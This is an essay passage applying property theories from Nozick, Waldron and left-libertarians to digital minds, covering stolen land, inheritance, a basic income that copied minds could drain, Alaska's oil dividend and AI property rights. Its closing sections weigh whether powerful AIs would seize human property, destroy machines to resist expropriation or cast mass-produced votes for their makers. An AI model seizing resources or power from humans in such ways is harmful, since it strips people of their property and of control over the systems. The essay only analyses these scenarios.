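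Waldron also argues that entitlements fade with time, according to an abstract by the legal scholar Douglas Sanderson reprinted in Turtle Talk's *Douglas Sanderson's "Against Supercession"* (2011). Sanderson replies that the wrongs are not merely historic, because Indigenous people alive today still suffer them. On this view, someone who keeps stolen property from its owner's children is wronging them now.

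In the Black Hills, supersession is more plausible for a family's house than for a national forest. Evicting people from their homes would harm people who had no part in the seizure of 1877, but returning federal forest need not make anyone homeless. The tribes' 2026 proposal would return only federal land.

An existing holder who uses Waldron's argument against digital minds risks weakening their own claim. If a drought can give F a right to water it once stole, it can also take away G's right to keep out a group that never stole anything. The arrival of 792 billion minds that need electricity would change circumstances at least as much as the settlement of New Zealand did. Waldron wants justice to attend to the needs and deserts of whoever is in a territory, "irrespective of how they or their ancestors got there", so a holder who relies on him to excuse an old theft can hardly exclude newcomers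 on the basis of history alone.

### Who may claim a stolen field?

Suppose a digital mind needs a site for solar panels, and the man who holds the best field inherited it from someone who took it by force. The mind was not the victim, so the theft gives it no claim, just as my neighbour does not acquire a right to my bicycle when somebody steals it. But the holder can no longer say that he is entitled to the field, so he needs some other reason why the mind should keep off it.

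The holder might say that the field belongs to **the victim's heirs**. If they exist and have inherited the claim, this is a good answer to the mind, but it also requires him to give up the field or reach an agreement with them. The mind gains nothing from the change of owner, because the heirs can use the entitlement defence that the holder has lost. In the Black Hills, the Sioux Nation could then refuse a company that wanted to build data centres. Many historians think that the Lakota, the western Sioux, had themselves driven other peoples from the hills in the eighteenth century, although Lakota tradition places their own origins there. Even if the historians are right, this would at most give other peoples a claim, and the United States still could not keep the hills on that ground.

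**The present possessor** also has some claim, especially if he bought the field honestly or built a house on it. English law has long protected possession against people with no better title. In a 1722 case, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The court held that the boy had a right to the jewel against everyone but its true owner. By the same reasoning, a digital mind with no better title may not seize the field.

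That rule is meant to stop people from seizing anything whose history is doubtful. But it protects possession to keep the peace, regardless of who acquired the thing justly, so it does not follow from Nozick's principles. A legislature that may protect faulty titles for the sake of peace may also attach conditions to them, such as a tax that supports destitute newcomers. The possessor could instead argue that a faulty title becomes sound after enough years, but that argument would also help a digital mind that occupied someone else's server and could wait that long.

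If nobody can identify the victims or their heirs, the field may belong to nobody. Rothbard thought that an innocent possessor then becomes the owner, as if he had been the first to use the land, but a left-libertarian would say that everyone, including digital minds, has a claim to an equal share of its value. On the left-libertarian view, digital minds therefore do best when the theft is so old or so badly recorded that no particular victim can come forward.

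### When human owners die

Even land that has always been justly held has to pass to someone when its owner dies. Steiner and Vallentyne argue that the dead have no rights, and so no right to leave property to anyone. On the choice-based theory of rights, the dead have none because they can no longer choose. The interest-based theory leads to the same result, since Steiner and Vallentyne count only the interests of beings with the potential for sentience, which the dead lack. On their view, whatever a person still owns at death is therefore abandoned and joins the natural resources to which everyone has an equal claim.

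This goes well beyond the egalitarian proviso, which in its narrowest form lets people keep whatever they have made. A house belongs to its builder while she lives, but if she dies still owning it, her children have no more claim to it than anyone else. In the original example, humans as a group would get only 1% of the house's value. If all present owners kept their property until they died, nearly everything humans own would pass into the common pool within about a century.

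Steiner and Vallentyne deny that owners have a right to bequeath, but they distinguish a true bequest from a "quasi-bequest", in which a living owner transfers a conditional right that takes effect when she dies, if the recipient is then alive. Once she makes the transfer, she may no longer sell or destroy the property. They admit that most real bequests could take this form, so denying this right would make little practical difference to anyone who planned ahead.

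People may make whatever lifetime gifts they like if equality covers only natural resources, but if it also covers things people have made, a recipient who already has more than an equal share may have to pay tax on a gift. Steiner and Vallentyne would set the tax at the rate that most benefits people with less than an equal share. That rate would normally be below 100%, because taking the whole gift would discourage people from saving up to give.

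The same view of death makes old thefts harder to rectify. If a robbed woman could not bequeath her house, it is hard to see how she could bequeath her claim against the robber. Unless she transferred the claim while she was alive, it too would pass to everyone when she died. Her descendants would then have no more right to compensation than anyone else, including digital minds. The Sioux Nation would keep its claim, because the nation still exists.

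Most right-libertarians think people may leave their property to whomever they choose, and Nozick's principle of transfer seemed to allow this. In *The Examined Life* (1989), however, he proposed a limit. He saw a bequest as an expression of love for particular people, but thought it unfair for wealth to pass to later generations whom the original earner never knew. He suggested a tax that would subtract the amount a person had inherited from the amount that person could leave. Someone who inherited 100 units and died with 150 could leave 50, and an heir who turned that 50 into 80 could leave 30.

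The proposal is still historical in that it depends on where the wealth came from, not on how it compares with other people's. But it interferes with voluntary transfers in a way that Nozick's 1974 theory forbade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick seemed in this book to repudiate parts of his earlier doctrine, though in 2001 he called the rumours of his "apostasy" from libertarianism "much exaggerated".

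Nozick's limit depends on owners dying, and a digital mind might not die. Suppose a human and a digital mind each inherit 100 units, and both investments grow at 3% a year after inflation. After 30 years, each has about 243. If the human dies then, she may leave only the 143 she added, and the same rule applies to her heirs every 30 years. After 300 years, her family's tenth bequest would be about 3,500 units, while the digital mind would have about 710,000. Few investments have grown that steadily for so long, but any positive return favors an owner who never has to make a bequest.

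Denying the right to bequeath would have a similar effect. Human property would keep returning to the common pool, from which digital minds would draw shares, while the minds' own property would never return. Even a mind switched off for centuries might keep what it owned, because a saved copy that someone could restart still has the potential for sentience. A rich human could also leave everything to a digital copy of himself through a quasi-bequest.

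Medieval England faced a comparable problem with the Church. When a landholder died, his lord could collect payments from the heir, and might get the land back if there was no heir. A monastery never died, so its lord lost these benefits permanently. In 1279 Edward I's Statute of Mortmain, from the French for "dead hand", forbade people to transfer land to religious bodies. A modern government could instead apply Nozick's subtraction to every owner every 80 years, say, whether or not the owner had died. This would treat humans and digital minds alike, and also cover family trusts.

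An equal share of natural resources raises the same difficulty. Steiner and Vallentyne leave open whether people should have equal opportunities over a whole life or for each year lived, though they lean towards whole lives. If a human lives 80 years and a digital mind 8,000, equal lifetime shares give the mind a hundredth as much per year as the human. Equal yearly shares would give it a hundred times as much in total, so the choice between them could matter to human heirs as much as the number of digital minds.

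## A basic income that copied minds could claim

Rules about inheritance and stolen land matter most to people who own something. A wage earner replaced by cheaper software may own little that a historical theory would protect. A common proposal for such people is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if taxes funded this income, digital minds with at least as strong a claim to it as humans could quickly exhaust the money.

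### Copying speed and living costs

Anyone with the hardware can copy a program exactly, and companies will keep building hardware as long as its output pays for it. Shulman and Bostrom infer that digital minds could achieve in a fraction of one human lifetime the population growth that would take humans several centuries. If companies kept adding digital minds until the last one earned only what it cost to run, wages would fall towards that cost, which might be too little for a human to live on. Copying could therefore leave humans in need of a basic income while multiplying the number of claimants.

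Digital minds would probably also cost less to support, since they need no food or housing and do not catch diseases. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a total of 120 months of digital life. The figure is only an illustration, and *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom cite no source for the claim that digital minds will be cheaper to support.

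According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the true numbers could differ by several orders of magnitude. The estimate counts AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, so it may include many that have no moral claims. The number also depends heavily on how much computation each mind needs. In a moderate scenario for 2050, a thousandth of the world's AI computing power could run about 32 million minds if each needed as much computation as a human brain, or about 23 billion if each needed only as much as a small language model from 2023.

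Both numbers are far below the 792 billion in the original example. But the estimate assumes that people will build digital minds to serve existing human needs, and a basic income for every mind would give them another reason to build them. Shulman points out in the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* that a company could program a mind to send back every dollar it received. Such a company could collect a basic income for each copy it made.

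### Equal payments and equal benefits

Suppose a human needs 120 units a year to live and a digital mind needs one, in line with the energy example. A government raises 960 billion units a year, exactly enough for 8 billion humans. Then 792 billion digital minds also qualify for the basic income. The table shows what happens if nobody has any other income.

| Rule | Each human gets | Each digital mind gets | Humans who can live on it |
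|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 120 | 0 | 8 billion |
| Equal payments | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| Whatever buys the most years of life | 120 or nothing | 1 | 1.4 billion |
| The same fraction of each one's needs | 66 | 0.55 | None |

Equal payments give each human 1% of what they need, while each digital mind gets slightly more than it needs and can spend the rest on copies. In the interview, Shulman says that minds that spend their income this way will make up a growing share of the population. Copying would stop paying for itself only when the payment fell to one unit, at about 952 billion digital minds. If someone then designed a mind that could live on a tenth of a unit, the payment could fall to that level.

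Shulman and Bostrom also consider unequal payments "rationed on an equal-benefits basis". They seem to mean that a year of life counts equally whoever lives it, so the money should go where it buys the most life. It would then support every digital mind before any human. In the table, this leaves enough for 1.4 billion people, but another 168 billion minds would use that up. If we measured life in subjective time, minds that think thousands of times faster than humans might do better still.

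Giving everyone the same fraction of what they need is no use to humans, even if it looks fairer, because humans cannot pause for half the year as a digital mind could.

### Why a ban on taking property does not settle the matter

A utilitarian might have to accept that all resources should go to the digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many deontological theories disagree, holding that giving away one's own possessions is often admirable but optional, and that redistributing other people's is forbidden. They reply that the conflict arises anyway from principles most people already accept: the state should not discriminate when it makes transfer payments, citizens should have equal votes, and people should be free to reproduce.

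A voter who wants a basic income accepts that the state may tax some people to support others. If that voter also thinks the state must treat equals equally and let them have as many children as they like, they cannot easily deny the income to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that to protect humans, the state would have to favour them over digital minds, restrict copying, or do some of both.

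Giving copied minds equal votes would make the problem worse. If each of the 792 billion minds could vote, they would control taxes, transfers and property law, and a company that could program its minds might control their votes. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) concludes that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must regulate their creation or modify the rule of one person, one vote. Nozick would object that a majority has no more right than an individual to take someone's property, but that objection applies equally to a human majority that votes for a basic income.

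### Protecting humans by abolishing the payment

Under Nozick's entitlement theory, neither the digital minds nor humans have a claim to a tax-funded basic income, because the money belongs to the taxpayers. The 792 billion new claimants would therefore not strain the budget, but only because the state may not tax people to fund a basic income.

Owners would fare much better than workers. A landlord would keep the land, but a cleaner who lost her job to a robot would have only her savings, because the theory does not protect wages against competition. Any claim she had to rectification would depend on past injustice, not on her lost wages.

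The entitlement theory does allow people to set up a basic income voluntarily. While they still had wages, they could pay into a fund that only humans could draw on. A digital mind would have no more grounds for complaint than a stranger left out of a will. But those who most needed the fund would be least able to pay into it, and people born later would depend on the founders' generosity. The option of such a fund gives workers a reason to save before digital labour becomes cheap, but it does not replace what they wanted from the state.

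### Transfers for humans, property rights against digital minds

Many people would probably prefer a mixed position, in which the state taxes owners to support humans but digital minds have no claim on either the owners or the budget. The state would then have to tell a rich taxpayer that human need can override a claim to justly acquired property, while telling a digital mind about to lose its electricity that its need does not. The history of the property is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

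One explanation is that humans need more. The Effective Altruism Forum post observes that many countries pay disability benefits to only some citizens, and few people call this unfair to the rest. A state could likewise pay each human 120 units and each digital mind one without discriminating against anyone. In the example, this would cost 1,752 billion units, and humans would receive 55% of the money as 1% of the recipients.

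This is a good answer to the claim that equal status requires equal payments. But it does not exclude digital minds, and it works only while the state can afford to meet everyone's needs. Ten further doublings of the digital population would raise the cost to more than 800 times the original budget.

Another explanation is that **people may favour their own group**. Shulman and Bostrom note that states already give more to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners. But they warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans, and ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They add that favouring those who share our social lives would not exclude digital minds working as advisers or personal assistants. They also mention contractarian theories, on which humans might be entitled to a larger share if they were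 much more powerful than digital minds. That would be a poor basis for a pension, since humans would lose their entitlement when they lost their power.

A more promising principle is that nobody may increase their share of a common budget by making copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share their voting power with their duplicates. The same rule could apply to income. A digital mind entitled to one unit could copy itself, but each of the two would then get half a unit. Companies that created minds from scratch would have to endow them first, as with a bond for creators. Payments to humans would stay the same however often digital minds copied themselves.

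Like the bond, the rule does not depend on favouring humans. Applied strictly, it would also make parents split their payments with their children, which few people want. A state could avoid this by dividing payments only when a population grew faster than, say, 2% a year, since human births add about 1.6%. Bostrom and Shulman give a reason for such limits in their later propositions. A universal safety net would always have required limits on reproduction in the very long run, and digital minds would make them necessary in the short run.

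This principle has nothing to do with acquisition or transfer, so defenders of the mixed position cannot get it from Nozick. It also gives digital minds more than those defenders intended, because it limits new claimants without dismissing the claims of minds that already exist. If someone breaks the rule and runs a billion minds without endowing them, those minds still have whatever claim their need gives them.

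### Alaska's oil money

A state can pay a basic income without taxing anyone's earnings if it already owns something valuable. In 1967 prospectors found huge oil reserves on state-owned land at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska. A 1976 amendment to the state's constitution set up the Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of Alaska's mineral income. The fund is now worth $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that nearly 600,000 Alaskans were each due to receive a $1,000 dividend this year, plus $200 to help with energy costs.

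Nozick's comparison between taxing earnings and forced labour does not apply to Alaska's dividend, since nobody has to work extra hours to fund it. A follower of Nozick could still ask how Alaska came to own the land. If the state owns it legitimately, the dividend is more like a company's payment to shareholders than a transfer from rich to poor. Shareholders are normally entitled to refuse shares to strangers, so perhaps the present members of a public fund are entitled to refuse to admit digital minds.

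Alaska once tried to pay earlier arrivals more. A 1980 law entitled each adult to $50 for every year of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state. A resident since 1959 would have received $1,050, and someone who had lived there for one year would have received $50. Two residents who had moved there in 1978 sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled the scheme unconstitutional by eight votes to one in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982).

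Alaska argued that under equal payments, residents who expected population growth to shrink their shares would press for risky investments and rapid drilling, to get as much as possible before newcomers arrived. The Court replied that this concern could not justify larger payments for years of residence before the law existed, but it did not decide whether Alaska could reward only future years. Humans who expected to share a fund with billions of digital minds would have an even stronger reason to spend it quickly.

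Alaska also wanted to reward residents for past contributions. The Court held that this was not a legitimate purpose, because a state could then divide all its benefits by length of residence. Justice Brennan wrote that the argument "proves far too much". The Court also noted the irony of making this argument in Alaska, where a state legislator had said that the oil pipeline could not have been built without newcomers. Digital minds might likewise produce much of the income that existing members refused to share with them.

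Justice O'Connor thought rewarding contributions could be a reasonable aim. But she observed that many native Alaskans, "including children and paupers", might have contributed nothing, and the state did not reduce their payments for that. Justice Rehnquist, who dissented, thought Alaska had good reason to reward people who had borne the unusual costs and hardships of its early years. His reasoning seems fair to the pioneers, but it does not support giving a share to a human baby and none to a new digital mind.

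The judgment does not show that Alaska must admit digital minds, because it concerned American citizens, who have a right to move between states, and people whom Alaska already accepted as residents. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division (2021), applicants must have lived in the state for a whole calendar year and must be citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum. A fund can therefore limit its membership, but once it has accepted people as equal members, it is harder to justify giving them a smaller share because they arrived late.

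Alaska does not treat its fund as the private property of its present members, since they cannot sell their shares or leave them to their heirs, and they lose the dividend if they move away for good. The Division's *Applying for a Child* explains that parents can apply for a baby born as late as 31 December of the qualifying year. The baby has contributed nothing and makes everyone else's payment slightly smaller. If Alaska admits babies on these terms, it cannot exclude digital minds merely because they are new or have not contributed. It can object that they might arrive too fast. If 99 digital minds qualified for every human recipient, this year's $1,200 dividend would fall to $12.

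The state could prevent this by dividing the fund now. Each recipient would get about $153,000 as private property, and digital minds that arrived later would have no claim to it under Nozick's theory. In the interview, Shulman similarly suggests a pension or endowment for existing humans that no later government could tax away. But children born after the division would also have no share unless someone gave them one. To protect those children, the state would have to set aside part of the fund for future humans, and it would then need a reason to reserve that part for humans alone.

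A need-based dividend would avoid this difficulty. An analysis for the Alaska Legislature found that a proposal to means-test the dividend appeared consistent with the *Zobel* judgment, because it would not create permanent classes based on past residency. A fund could likewise pay humans more than digital minds on the basis of living costs, provided it also limited copying.

The members' right to exclude others depends on where the money came from. If they saved it from their wages, the entitlement theory lets them keep it for themselves, and a left-libertarian who equalises only natural resources could agree. If it came from oil, the left-libertarian will say that they never owned more than their equal share of its value. On that view, Alaskans should also share the money with people in Malawi and Bangladesh, whether or not anyone creates a digital mind.

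### A ten-thousandth for humanity

Shulman and Bostrom think there are options between humans keeping everything and losing everything. They compare three policies for dividing resources between humans and what they call super-beneficiaries, beings that get far more well-being from resources than any human could. Policy A gives everything to humans, policy B gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

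For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, C is about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C might also be at least 90% as good as A for ordinary humans, because digital minds could make the economy vastly richer. So people who do not yet know which policy will win, or which moral theory is right, have a good reason to settle on C.

Because C gives humans only 0.01% of total resources, the total would have to be 10,000 times what humanity has today for humans to be no poorer. In the original example, equal shares would give humans 1%, a hundred times as much. But under equal shares, the human fraction shrinks as digital minds multiply, while under C it stays fixed. Once there are more than about 80 trillion digital minds, humans would get more under C.

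The 90% figure is harder to defend. The Effective Altruism Forum post criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for not explaining it, and suggests that they may be relying on diminishing returns, since more money helps people less once they are rich. Ordinary diminishing returns may not be enough. Suppose that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount to human well-being. Humans have 10,000 times less under C than under A, so they lose four such increases. For that loss to be only a tenth of their well-being, A would have to put them forty increases above the point where life is barely worth living, with 10<sup>40</sup> times the resources they would have at that point. They would need far less if well-being stops rising at some high standard of living, but the post notes that Bostrom had suggested elsewhere that humans might find expensive new ways to live better.

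Bostrom and Shulman's later propositions repeat the split but also suggest, more tentatively, that existing humanity might control about 10% of all natural resources and wealth, distributed broadly among people. That is a thousand times the earlier share. Both figures are possible terms for a settlement, not conclusions from a theory of what humans are owed, and the right terms would depend on how much there was to divide.

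Shulman and Bostrom defend continued human property rights in the same spirit, as a "wise practical compromise" that could respect moral uncertainty and reduce conflict, whether or not it is best according to fundamental moral theory. They compare it to how society protects minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. Most of these examples support looking after those who need it. Only the royal family resembles a landowner whose privileges came from the past, and many people who firmly support care for the elderly would still abolish the monarchy.

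This defence therefore protects humanity's share but not any particular person's holdings. Whether one billionaire owns the whole 0.01% or all humans divide it equally makes no difference to the utilitarian side of the bargain. A historical theory would forbid the equal division if the billionaire had acquired everything justly. The compromise leaves humans free to choose equal division, which matters a great deal to the half of humanity that owns almost nothing.

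A basic income may be less secure than a property right. Digital minds that think a million times faster than humans would have a million years of experience in one calendar year, and Shulman doubts that ordinary institutions would last that long unless someone designed them to be very stable. He and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold the arrangement. They recognise that engineering the minds' agreement may be wrong, but point out that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences.

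Filmer's objection to Grotius applies here too, since humans would make the compromise before most of the digital minds existed. Minds built to approve of it would not have consented in any sense Filmer would have recognised. But with 99.99% of the resources, digital minds could have good lives while leaving humans their share, so they would have much less reason to reject the arrangement than Malthus's hungry man had to reject his exclusion from the feast.

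## A digital mind that earns, saves and claims unowned resources

Under a historical theory, newcomers have no right to a share of what others already hold, but they may acquire things in the same ways as anyone else. If a digital mind owns itself, it owns its labour, so it may sell that labour, keep the wages, buy land or shares, and claim things that nobody owns. Eventually this could leave humans with a smaller fraction of the world's wealth than equal division would have.

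### What the law allows in 2026

AI agents can already shop and book travel with a user's money, but they own none of it. In the Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein point out that AI systems are themselves property. An AI system has no right to its wages and cannot make an enforceable contract. If it refuses to work, its owner can delete it and train a more compliant one.

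Legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI systems legal personhood, declare them non-conscious or make related provisions, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved another in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2, and calls such laws premature. Ohio's bill, which bears most directly on property, would forbid AI systems to own anything, hold a leading position in a business or marry, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

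An entitlement theorist cannot treat such laws as decisive, because on Nozick's view people have rights that legislatures must respect. Until 1870, English law gave a wife's wages to her husband. On a historical theory, those husbands were keeping money that belonged to their wives, and a company that kept the wages of a self-owning digital mind would be keeping money that belonged to that mind. Whether Ohio's bill would wrong any AI system depends on whether any AI system is a person, which the legislature cannot settle by declaring that none is.

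### Does the mind owe anything for its creation?

Suppose the law changes and a company starts a digital mind that owns itself. The mind works all 8,760 hours of the year at $5 an hour and rents hardware and power for $3 an hour, so it earns $43,800 and could save $17,520. The company asks the mind to pay back the cost of its training before saving anything.

Companies might stop building such minds if they could never recover the cost of training them. In a February 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 48), Guive Assadi recalls the host, Daniel Filan, asking whether property rights for AIs were "secretly an AI pause proposal". Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize and supports such rights, answers that companies could train AIs that want to hand over their wages, or that the law could give a company some share of an AI's earnings, as Salib and Goldstein also suggest. Assadi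 and Filan also consider treating the training cost as a signing bonus. But Assadi believes that training accounts for about half of a model's lifetime cost, and doubts that any employer has ever paid half of a worker's total compensation as a signing bonus.

These proposals explain how a company might get its money back, but not why the mind would owe it. On Nozick's theory, people owe what they have agreed to pay and compensation for wrongs they have done. The mind agreed to nothing before it existed, and it wronged nobody by coming to exist. It received a great benefit, but Nozick denied that people must pay for benefits they never asked for, such as the neighbours' broadcasts.

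Parents also spend a great deal on raising their children. Locke thought children owed their parents lifelong honour, including support, and that how much they owed depended on the father's "care, cost, and kindness" in bringing them up. But he also held that a debt of gratitude gives nobody authority over the debtor, even if it is too large to repay. In her 1979 essay *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?*, the philosopher Jane English argued that grown children owe no repayment, because parents make their sacrifices without being asked. She thought that what grown children ought to do for their parents comes from the love between them.

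Some laws make adults support their parents. In 2012 a Pennsylvania appeals court upheld a judgment of about $93,000 against a man whose mother had not paid her nursing-home bill. The duty under that law depends on the parent's poverty and the child's means, not on what the child cost to raise, and a parent who abandoned the child for ten years may lose the claim. A profitable company could not use this reasoning to recover the cost of training a digital mind.

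If Kant was right that people who choose to create someone must support them, a company also cannot charge a mind it created for its early upkeep, just as parents cannot bill their daughter for her school lunches. Expensive professional training goes beyond upkeep, but the company still chose to provide it before the mind could accept or refuse.

The size of any debt would also be arbitrary. If training cost $1 billion and the company runs a million copies, each owes $1,000, which the mind in our example could save in three weeks. If the company runs ten copies, each owes $100 million for the same training and would need about 5,700 years to pay. A permanent share of earnings avoids this problem, but at 10% the mind would pay $4,380 a year for as long as it worked. Nozick argued that people who can claim part of someone's labour without their agreement become part-owners of that person. He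 was writing about taxes, but the argument applies at least as well to a creator's share.

A company could train a digital mind to want to give the company its wages. This may look more compatible with self-ownership, since a gift is a just transfer, but the company has created the wish to give in order to receive the gifts. Parents shape their children's wishes too, yet a father who raised his son to hand over all his wages for life would have a weak claim to the money. Nozick's followers would have to decide whether such a transfer confers title, because if it does, self-ownership protects a digital mind from everyone except the company that designed it.

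### Reasons to let it keep the rest

Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would gain by letting AIs keep much of what they earn. They consider AI systems that are as capable as people and have some goals humans do not share. If such a system were owned, it would have as little reason as a serf to work hard or invent things for its owner. It also could not move to wherever it was most useful, since OpenAI, for example, would be unlikely to let its best models do research for Anthropic. Nobody could hold the system to a contract or sue it for damage. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights to own property and make contracts, and basic tort rights to protect them against threats and injury.

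Their evidence comes from human history, including a study which found that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18%. But engineers have some control over what a program wants, which nobody had over serfs. If a company could reliably build a mind that loved working for nothing, the economic case for paying it would be much weaker. An entitlement theorist would still have to say that the mind owned its labour.

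Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs with property would take resources that humans could otherwise have used. Even if AIs consumed half of everything, they argue, faster growth would eventually make the human half larger than the whole would have been without AI property rights. If those rights raised growth from 3% a year to 5%, this would take about 36 years, and many of the people who went without those resources would die before then. Salib and Goldstein would deal with inequality by taxing large fortunes, whether humans or AIs held them. Nozick's theory rules this out, so a follower of Nozick can accept their case for AI property but not the tax that would make it safer for poor humans.

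Some defenders of economic rights for AIs add that secure property would slow the growth of the digital population. As land and power became scarce, their prices would rise, and creating another mind would be profitable less often. A larger population would also bring more trade and invention, so humans could become richer even as their share of total wealth fell. But rising prices restrain only creators who bear the cost of the minds they make. If each new mind can claim public support, such as an unrestricted basic income, its creator can pass the cost on to everyone else, and rising prices will do much less to discourage copying.

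### Owning 9% without losing anything

The mind in our example has no debt to its creator, so it invests $17,520 every year at 5% after inflation. It has about $3.7 million after 50 years and $46 million after 100. No human worker could save for 100 years, and the mind never has to retire or divide its estate.

Most digital minds would not do as well. Once copying had driven the wage from $5 an hour down to the $3 that hardware and power cost, a new mind would save nothing, however long it worked. A rich early mind could then give a later one that owned nothing the same argument human landowners had once given both of them, that it acquired its property justly and that arriving late creates no claim.

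The early minds' savings could still eventually exceed everything humans own, for example if human holdings stay at 100 units while digital holdings start at 1 and double every year.

| Year | Human holdings | Digital holdings | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 5 | 100 | 32 | 76% |
| 7 | 100 | 128 | 44% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | 9% |
| 14 | 100 | 16,384 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 100 | 1,048,576 | 0.01% |

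After ten years humans own about 9% of the total, although nobody has taken anything from them. After fourteen years their share is below the 1% that equal division would have left them in the example of 792 billion digital minds. But each human still has all 100 units, whereas equal division left each with about two.

An entitlement theorist would not object to any row of the table. If the minds earned, made or bought everything they have, each of their holdings has a just history, and so does each human holding. The humans' original 99% was the total of what individuals owned, such as houses, farms and shares, and they still own those things. A human who objects that 9% is too little would have to invoke a patterned principle, and Nozick used the example of Wilt Chamberlain's $250,000 to argue against such principles. If humans may appeal to history to resist equal shares in year 0, they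 cannot abandon it in year 10 because the newcomers have done well.

We would expect human holdings to stay at 100 if humans spent all the income from their property. Humans who cared about their share could instead reinvest that income in the same fast-growing businesses as the digital minds. Their holdings would then grow too, and the minds would catch up only by saving wages. This option is useful to people with something to invest. Assadi expects AIs to control most property eventually, almost regardless of what humans decide, because AIs will earn higher wages and invest them.

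### When prices rise

A person whose holdings stay the same can still become poorer if other people's wealth pushes up prices. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that for most things, what matters is how much you have, not how much others have. He makes an exception for scarce goods that many people want, such as houses with a sea view. Richer neighbours may outbid your descendants for these, and this problem grows as the neighbours' tastes become more like yours.

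Digital minds need power and places to put machines. If land earns more from solar panels than from crops, owners of solar panels will bid for farmland, and food will become more expensive even though digital minds don't eat. People who own farmland would gain as its price rose, while people who rent their homes and buy their food would lose. Hanson mentions horses as an extreme case, because once cars replaced them, most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

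Nozick's proviso doesn't protect a tenant from a rise in rent, because that is a loss from ordinary competition. But his limit on buying up drinkable water should also apply to food and farmland. It would take effect when purchases left someone worse off than in a world without property, which in the earlier wheat example meant fewer than 10 bushels a year. Suppose a woman with no land has an income of 120 units a year and wheat costs 4 units a bushel, so she can buy 30 bushels. If digital minds bid up the price of land until wheat costs 12 units, she can buy only 10 bushels, and nobody owes her anything. If wheat reaches 15 units, she can buy only 8, and the landowners must together make up the other 2 bushels.

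She therefore has no claim until she has lost two-thirds of her food. A follower of Nozick could even argue that the baseline is well below 10 bushels each, because the wild earth could feed only a small fraction of eight billion people. The proviso is even harder to apply to energy. People without property could gather firewood, so it might guarantee a little warmth, but it would not cover electricity, because nobody in that world had any.

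### Would rich digital minds leave human property alone?

A human with a small share of a vast economy could still live well if the owners of the rest respected that share. Hanson thought they might, and in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) he compares choosing what robots to build with choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they should care more that the locals obey the law and respect their property than that the locals share their values. If robots kept the peace with humans by the same law they used among themselves, human "retirement income" should buy a comfortable place in a very rich world.

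This assumes that humans have enough wealth to retire on. People in the poorest half of humanity own about €6,500 on average, which would yield €325 a year at 5%.

It also leaves open why robots that no longer needed humans would obey the law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson, starts from the idea that powerful AIs would seem to gain by taking a person's property whenever its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of what the person might produce with it. If the person produced nothing, the AIs would seem to gain whenever the property was worth more than the cost of stealing it.

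In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi adds that expropriation would also hurt the thief by alarming every other owner. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a war against them. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because owners everywhere would fear being next, and would stop working and investing. AIs would have the same reason not to expropriate humans, even if humans did no useful work, but only if the AIs held property of their own that they could lose.

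Filan objects that AIs could distinguish owners who produce something from owners who don't, whereas the states have no such way to distinguish themselves from Alaska. If AIs took property only from unproductive owners, productive AIs would have nothing to fear. Assadi replies that AIs that are useful today will later become obsolete. An AI that expects to live on its savings after better models replace it will not want a rule that lets others take property from owners who no longer work.

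Filan also points out that an AI can gain more from conquest than a human state can, because it can run copies of itself on the captured machines. Assadi answers that computers are much easier to destroy than land, so AIs facing expropriation could destroy the machines the attackers wanted. Weaker AIs might also refuse to work for a stronger group that had robbed humans, or demand higher wages.

The treatment of animals is harder for Assadi to explain. Humans kill pigs, although they could have worried that more powerful beings would one day treat humans the same way. Assadi first says that pigs do not respect anyone's rights either. Filan replies that Assadi's argument relied on the middle party fearing the strongest, not on the weakest respecting anyone's rights. Assadi's better answer is that most people have never thought about how future AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know from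 the start that more capable ones are coming. This is plausible, but Filan believes that even among people who work on AI risk, vegetarians are a minority, though a larger one than in the general population.

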